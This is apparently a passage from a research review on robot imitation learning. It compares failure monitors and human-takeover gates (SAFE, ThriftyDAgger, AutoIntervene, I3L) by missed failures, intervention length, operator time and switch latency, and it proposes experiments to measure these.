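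*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that reads the internal features of a vision-language-action model and learns from both failures and successes. It is meant to work on tasks that were not in its training data. The evaluation plots balanced accuracy against detection time as the permitted false-alarm rate α varies. SAFE had the best curves on two of the four simulated benchmarks and was level with the best alternatives on the other two. The detection time counts a failure that the monitor never flags as if the warning had come at the very end, so an earlier average can mean quicker warnings, fewer missed failures or both.

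The guarantee on false alarms was unreliable here too. The thresholds came from tasks the monitor had seen, while the test used new ones. The share of successful attempts without a warning was close to the intended 1 − α on two of five benchmarks and lower on the other three.

*SAFE* also reports how well the scores separate failed from successful attempts across all thresholds, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. On a physical arm with 13 tasks, this probability was 87% for tasks in the training data and 64% for new ones. In simulation, it averaged 78% for new tasks.

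The table below converts those percentages into the share of failures missed when the threshold lets a given share of successful attempts trigger a needless request. It assumes that the scores of successful and failed attempts follow two bell curves of equal width, which will be only roughly true of real scores.

| Probability that a failed attempt scores higher | 20% needless | 5% needless | 1% needless |
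|---|---|---|---|
| 87% (physical arm, familiar tasks) | 23% missed | 53% missed | 77% missed |
| 78% (simulation, new tasks) | 40% missed | 71% missed | 89% missed |
| 64% (physical arm, new tasks) | 63% missed | 87% missed | 97% missed |

On this estimate, keeping needless requests close to zero means that most failures go unnoticed, even with the best of these scores. The score matters as much as the threshold. At 20% needless requests, moving from a familiar task to a new one lets about as many more failures go unnoticed as tightening the threshold on the familiar task from 20% to about 3% needless requests.

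#### Whether the warning comes in time

Detecting a failure is useful only if the expert can still prevent it. The *SAFE* evaluation compared the timing of the monitor's warnings with when a person watching the recording would have taken over. With α at 0.15, the monitor often warned first. On one simulated benchmark, it flagged 40% of the failures right after the first time step. The robot has hardly moved by then, so the score must depend more on the task or the scene than on any mistake. A warning that early would be accurate, but the expert would have to do nearly the whole task.

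Other failures have no clear starting point. A robot that keeps missing a grasp may succeed on the next try, and some attempts looked fine to the person watching until time ran out. The *SAFE* paper describes these late cases as probably hard for any monitor to detect.

Attempt length can also distort the comparison. In three of the benchmarks, the simulator ends an attempt as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed attempts are always the longest, and a score that only counted seconds would separate them perfectly from successes. *SAFE* therefore cut all attempts at a task to the length of the shortest one when comparing scores. An experimenter who counts missed failures needs a similar precaution, or a gate that fires near the time limit will appear to catch every failure.

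### An experiment to measure missed failures

Neither group of studies fully shows how many failures go unnoticed when requests become rarer. The takeover methods have realistic budgets, but their scores, exit rules and policies all differ, and Hoque and colleagues tried only one budget. The monitoring studies vary the threshold on fixed recordings, but they choose it based on false alarms and nobody takes over.

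A decisive experiment would use one trained policy and one gate, and change only the budget. The robot would first make several hundred attempts without help. In each failed attempt, people would mark the last moment when a rescue was still possible, without seeing the gate's scores. The researchers would then find when the gate would have made its first request in each attempt under budgets of, say, 0.25%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4% of steps. A failure would count as missed if the gate made no request by the marked moment.

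If the robot fails a quarter of the time, 400 attempts would include about 100 failures, enough to measure a miss rate of 20% to within about 8 percentage points. Comparisons between budgets would be more precise, since all the budgets would use the same attempts. The physical recordings for *SAFE* already include enough attempts for this kind of analysis, with 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks.

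Recordings can't show whether the expert would have succeeded after taking over, or what would have happened after she returned control. A smaller live test at two or three of the budgets, with the same exit rule at each, would check both. It would make sense to let the robot learn from the corrections at each budget only after that test, with several training runs per setting, since a policy trained on fewer corrections will visit different states and fail in different places.

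## Whether fewer, longer interventions save the expert's time

Once an expert has answered a request, the exit rule determines how long she stays in control. LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger keep her there for a long stretch because each interruption burdens her and, according to Hoque and his co-authors, the robot learns more from sustained corrections. But in *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi argue that a prolonged intervention dilutes the training data with behaviour the robot already has.

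AutoIntervene also sets a stricter test for returning control than for taking it, so Tang and Zhi are not defending SafeDAgger's quick returns. Both sides want the expert to stay until the difficulty is over, but they disagree about the steps after that.

Suppose the expert needs 10 seconds to resolve a difficulty and can then either leave or keep steering for another 30 seconds. She has one hour in total for the robot, including handovers.

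| Time lost per intervention, both switches | Difficulties resolved if she leaves at once | Difficulties resolved if she stays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 240 | 80 |
| 60 seconds | 51 | 36 |

The expert resolves more difficulties by leaving at once, even when handovers are slow. Staying saves time only if it prevents another request. With a 5-second handover, another request would take 15 seconds in all, so steering for 30 extra seconds can't save time even if it prevents one. With a 60-second handover, another request would take 70 seconds, so staying saves time if it prevents one more than 43% of the time. Staying may also be worthwhile if the extra steps improve the policy.

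A simulation in *AURA* (2026), a study of robots that share control with a person in city streets, shows the same trade-off. When each simulated takeover lasted one, two or three seconds instead of 0.2, takeovers became less frequent because longer ones absorbed some later ones, but the person's total time in control increased. No people took part, so the result doesn't include the time a person would need to switch tasks.

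### ThriftyDAgger's user study

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger with ten participants, some with no background in robotics, who each supervised three simulated robots on the ring-threading task. Between requests for help, they played Concentration, a memory game of matching cards. When a chime sounded, they switched screens and took control. If several robots needed help, participants helped them one at a time before returning to the game.

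Each participant used SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger in random order, for 350 steps each. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots instead of playing and decided for themselves when to step in. The table shows averages per participant. The rows for actions per intervention and steering time per success are calculated from the other rows.

| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | HG-DAgger |
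|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| Expert actions | 234 | 220 | 179 | 198 |
| Actions per intervention | 11 | 22 | 23 | 19 |
| Task successes, all robots | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| Card pairs found | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 | – |
| Steps each robot spent waiting | 38 | 37 | 26 | – |
| Time spent steering | 448 s | 415 s | 365 s | 533 s |
| Total time | 613 s | 610 s | 626 s | 793 s |
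| Steering time per success | 149 s | 81 s | 40 s | 104 s |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure of the expert's effort and the robots' performance. With it, the robots completed 80% more tasks and participants found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger. HG-DAgger's 533 seconds understates the burden on participants, who had to watch the robots for the full 793 seconds.

Participants also rated their mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5. The ratings were similar for LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger and considerably higher for SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger. Hoque and colleagues report that participants found it cumbersome to track three robots under HG-DAgger. Under SafeDAgger, participants made little progress in the game and felt they were repeatedly called to help robots in very similar states.

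The study doesn't isolate the effect of intervention length. LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger had interventions of almost the same length, yet ThriftyDAgger's robots succeeded nearly twice as often. The two methods also differ in when they request help and in their tests for returning control.

Comparing SafeDAgger with LazyDAgger comes closer to testing the effect of intervention length, since both predict action discrepancy. LazyDAgger's interventions were twice as long as SafeDAgger's and fewer than half as many. Successes rose from 3.0 to 5.1, but steering time fell by only 7%. The robots waited just as long for help, because each intervention kept the participant away from the other robots for longer. LazyDAgger probably also had a higher entry limit, as it did in the training runs, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

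#### What each interruption cost in the study

The steering times suggest that handovers took little time. Participants spent 1.9 seconds per action under SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, and 2.0 under ThriftyDAgger. If each takeover had added a long delay to the steering time, SafeDAgger's figure would have been clearly higher, because its interventions were half as long.

The delay might instead have reduced the time participants had for the game. Subtracting steering time from total time leaves 165 seconds for the game under SafeDAgger and 194 under LazyDAgger. Participants found about 6.4 pairs per minute of that time under both. If every intervention had taken five seconds away from play, they would have lost two thirds of their game time under SafeDAgger but only a quarter under LazyDAgger, and their rates would have been very different. Under ThriftyDAgger the rate was 7.6 pairs per minute.

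This is a rough calculation from group averages, and scores varied widely between participants. Queued requests may also have merged several of SafeDAgger's interventions into one break from the game. Still, the measured savings seem to come mainly from fewer expert actions rather than fewer interruptions. Participants only had to change screens on one computer, so their handovers were much quicker than if they had to walk to a robot. Frequent interruptions did make them more frustrated, which isn't reflected in the time measurements.

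### Whether longer corrections teach more

A long intervention may still save the expert time overall if it makes the robot need less help later. The ThriftyDAgger training runs offer some evidence. The table lists the methods by average intervention length in peg insertion. "Corrections" is the number of steps the expert took during training, and "alone" is the number of successes in 100 attempts without help.

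| Method | Peg insertion: steps per intervention | Corrections | Alone | Block stacking: steps per intervention | Corrections | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 5 | 1,540 | 24 | 5 | 2,710 | 3 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk score | 11 | 936 | 49 | 8 | 841 | 31 |
| LazyDAgger | 12 | 996 | 48 | 15 | 1,263 | 40 |
| HG-DAgger | 14 | 1,705 | 57 | 14 | 2,858 | 56 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty score | 43 | 2,555 | 49 | 52 | 1,922 | 8 |
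| ThriftyDAgger | 49 | 4,153 | 73 | 27 | 4,196 | 52 |

On both tasks, the robot learned least from SafeDAgger's interventions, which were the shortest, even though SafeDAgger collected more corrections than LazyDAgger. This supports the case against very brief takeovers. Beyond about ten steps, the benefit of longer interventions is much less clear. In peg insertion, the version without the novelty score used almost three times as many corrections as the version without the risk score, and the two policies succeeded equally often. In block stacking, the version without the novelty score used more than twice as many corrections and succeeded far less often, probably because it made only 37 requests, so its corrections covered few kinds of difficulty.

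In peg insertion, the full ThriftyDAgger method did best and had the longest interventions, but it also collected by far the most corrections. In block stacking, HG-DAgger did about as well with a third fewer corrections. Each row of the table is a single training run, and the runs differ in when they requested help as well as for how long, so we can't tell from the table how much intervention length matters.

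The quality of people's corrections matters too. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports a study in simulation with eight people already familiar with steering robots. They tended to intervene when the robot had stopped making progress. Measured against the shortest way to finish from the same point, every participant's interventions were less efficient than their complete demonstrations. Based on estimates of each action's long-term value, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the case.

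A participant may have steered badly because the robot was in an awkward position, or because the participant had only just taken control. In the second case, a longer intervention would contain a larger share of good actions. The reported figures don't separate these explanations, so on their own they don't show whether longer interventions save the expert's time. They do weaken the assumption that each extra step from a person is a good example.

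### The argument that long interventions dilute the training data

Tang and Zhi's argument depends partly on how AutoIntervene samples its training data. After each round of interventions, it draws a third of its training examples from the new interventions and two thirds from earlier data. Suppose an operator takes 10 seconds to recover from a failed grasp and then steers for 10 more seconds through movements the robot already performs well. Only half of the new examples then show the recovery, so the recovery makes up 17% of the training examples instead of 33%.

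Dilution is weaker if the system pools all the data, as ThriftyDAgger does. With 2,687 steps of demonstrations and 1,000 useful corrective steps, the corrections make up 27% of the data. Adding 1,000 steps of familiar behaviour would reduce that to 21%. A system could also trim the familiar steps before training, so dilution is a weaker objection to long interventions than the time they take.

#### AutoIntervene's experiments

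Tang and Zhi tested their method on nine physical tasks with a two-armed robot. On seven of them, they compared it with manual switching, in which an operator chose when to take and return control. Both methods began with the same policy, trained on 30 demonstrations per task. In each of two rounds, the researchers kept the interventions from five successful attempts per task and retrained the policy. They then tested each policy 25 times without help. They also compared a policy trained on ten additional complete demonstrations instead of interventions.

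| Average over seven tasks | Success without help | Additional operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 31% | – |
| Ten more complete demonstrations | 56% | 466 s |
| Manual switching, round 1 | 46% | 78 s |
| Manual switching, round 2 | 69% | 180 s |
| AutoIntervene, round 1 | 59% | 66 s |
| AutoIntervene, round 2 | 80% | 123 s |

After two rounds, AutoIntervene had a success rate 11 percentage points higher than manual switching and needed 32% less operator time. It succeeded more often on five of the seven tasks, had one fewer success on each of the other two, and needed less operator time on six. The largest gains in success, 24 points each, were in folding a towel and packing it in a bag with pegs (60% against 36%) and in packing a towel into a box (84% against 60%). On packing a lidded box, it nearly halved the operator's time.

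Tang and Zhi attribute the gain to interventions that end sooner. An operator who returns control manually has to judge that the robot has recovered and then press a button, so the recording can continue into familiar states. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The two methods also started interventions at different moments, and TimelyDAgger's drawer experiment showed that better timing at the start can improve a policy considerably.

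The operator time also excludes handovers and time spent watching. After two rounds, the retained attempts averaged 12 seconds of steering each under AutoIntervene and 18 under manual switching. If the automatic gate caused one more intervention per attempt than manual switching, a handover of about six seconds would cancel that saving. The paper doesn't give the number of interventions for this comparison. But handovers on this robot should be quick for an operator who is already present, because the control arms copy the robot's movements while the policy is running.

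The other two tasks were longer and had no manual comparison. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 28% to 88% for packing two towels into a box, and from 8% to 48% for packing two towels and a cable into a bag. Ten more demonstrations gave 52% on the box task and 28% on the bag task.

#### Interventions that last too long because the exit rule fails

In a separate test, the researchers moved the lidded box by 5 cm during ten packing attempts so that the robot's grasp failed. They then checked whether each gate requested help in time and returned control once the operator had put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid. AutoIntervene did both in all ten attempts. LazyDAgger requested help in time in 40% of cases and never returned control, because the policy's proposed actions stayed far from the operator's throughout the recovery.

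RND-DAgger requested help in time in 80% of cases, but most of its requests were unnecessary because its single threshold made control switch back and forth repeatedly. It never returned control at the right moment with a waiting rule of five steps. With 30 steps it usually did, but it also returned control at many wrong moments. In ten more attempts with the box in its normal position, LazyDAgger made unnecessary requests in eight, RND-DAgger in nine, and AutoIntervene in none.

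These results come from one stage of one task, and the researchers took the other methods' threshold rules from the original papers instead of tuning them for this robot. But the results show that an intervention can run long because the exit rule doesn't detect recovery. In that case, the expert's time in control is a poor measure of how much help the robot needed.

### Counting takeovers and time separately

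Total operator time doesn't show whether people intervened less often or more briefly. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, measured both. They tested two simulated tasks and six physical ones, including four long household tasks for a two-armed mobile robot. The operator watched the robot and decided when to step in. On the physical robots, the operator took control by touching the handle of a control arm or using a handheld controller, and returned control by letting go.

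The researchers collected four rounds of 25 episodes per task and retrained the policy after each. Between the first and last rounds, the average number of takeovers per episode fell by 63%, the share of steps under human control by 70%, and the total time under human control by 72%. The average takeover therefore became about a quarter shorter, but most of the time saved came from having fewer takeovers. The takeover count excludes those shorter than 15 video frames, about half a second.

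The final policies succeeded without help in an average of 94% of attempts, compared with 58% for policies trained on the same number of additional demonstrations. The remaining takeovers happened mostly at particular difficult steps. When packing books, operators eventually gave little help with picking up the books but still often helped lift the basket, which requires both grippers to reach the handles at the same time. In the household tasks, operators used the base and torso as well as the arms.

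Three operators with different levels of experience also trained a robot to hang up a mug. In the first round, one controlled the robot 35% of the time and the other two about 16%. After three rounds, their cumulative shares were 20%, 12% and 15%. Some of this variation is chance, since each round had only 25 episodes, but the first-round gap is large enough that a comparison of exit rules should use the same people for every rule.

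I3L also provides some indirect evidence about dilution. In simulation, Ai and colleagues compared training on demonstrations and corrections alone with training that also included the robot's own steps. Adding these steps made little difference to success when the task was to open a fridge and pick up a radio (88% against 90%), but on a task with strawberries, success fell from 93% to 11%. The robot's own steps can include mistakes, unlike the end of a good intervention, so the strawberry result is weak evidence about dilution by an expert. The fridge result suggests that a lot of familiar behaviour in the training data needn't do much harm.

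Ai and colleagues measured only the time operators spent in control, but the operators kept watching even when they weren't steering. The reduction in their total time would therefore be much smaller than 72%.

### How long people take to switch

Whether longer interventions save time depends on the switch latency L, which the equipment partly determines. On I3L's mobile robot, control passes gradually from the policy to the operator over two seconds, and the operator's commands stay in force for 0.3 seconds after release. These delays are design settings, and the operator also needs time to understand the scene.

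Psychologists have measured how long people take to resume a task after an interruption. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, people doing a computer task with a fixed sequence of steps took 2.1 seconds to resume after short interruptions and 4.2 seconds after long ones. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* reports delays of only 0.5 to 0.6 seconds. The length of the interruption had no significant effect on the delay, but where it came in the task had a slight effect.

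Some of these resumption times are shorter than the cutoff latency for LazyDAgger's physical fabric task, which is roughly three seconds if each action takes ten seconds, and others are longer, so we can't tell from them which method would take less time. None of the participants had to steer a robot, and a real supervisor may be doing something harder to resume, such as writing a report.

The burden formulas treat L as a constant, so they don't account for the longer delay after long interruptions. The longer an expert helps a robot, the longer she is away from her own work. If two short interventions each add 2.1 seconds to her return and one long intervention adds 4.2, merging the two short ones into the long one doesn't shorten her return to work, though it still saves one trip to the controls.

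The effect may be different when her own task changes while she is away. Labonté and Vachon (2021), in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, asked 110 people to follow moving dots on a screen and interrupted them with arithmetic for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while the dots kept moving. People who were better at visual search resumed faster after the 15-second and 30-second interruptions, but not after the 5-second ones. People with higher working memory capacity answered more accurately, however long the interruption was. This suggests that people rely on memory after interruptions of any length, but after longer ones they also have to look for what has changed. Someone supervising several robots also returns to a changed scene whenever she has been helping one of them.

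### An experiment that varies only the exit rule

A direct test would vary only the exit rule and keep the trained policy, the gate's entry thresholds and the experts the same. The expert might return control as soon as the policy's proposals are acceptable, wait until the risk falls below the median, or finish the episode. Each condition would use the same number of expert minutes, measured from when the expert stops her own task until she resumes it. The researchers would then retrain a copy of the policy on each condition's corrections and test it without expert help.

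A comparison at equal numbers of corrections would hide the extra handovers that short interventions require. The experiment would also need to test at least two switch latencies, such as an operator already at the controls and one working in another room, because the best exit rule may well differ between them.

A simpler experiment could test dilution on its own. Researchers would record long interventions, make a copy with the steps after recovery removed, and train one policy on each version with the same settings. Both policies would learn from the same takeovers, so only the extra steps could explain a systematic difference. Repeating this with pooled data and with a fixed share of samples reserved for new corrections would show how much the sampling method matters.

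Either experiment would need about 225 test attempts per condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between AutoIntervene and manual switching (80% against 69%). Each would also need several training runs per condition to separate the effect of the exit rule from chance differences in training.
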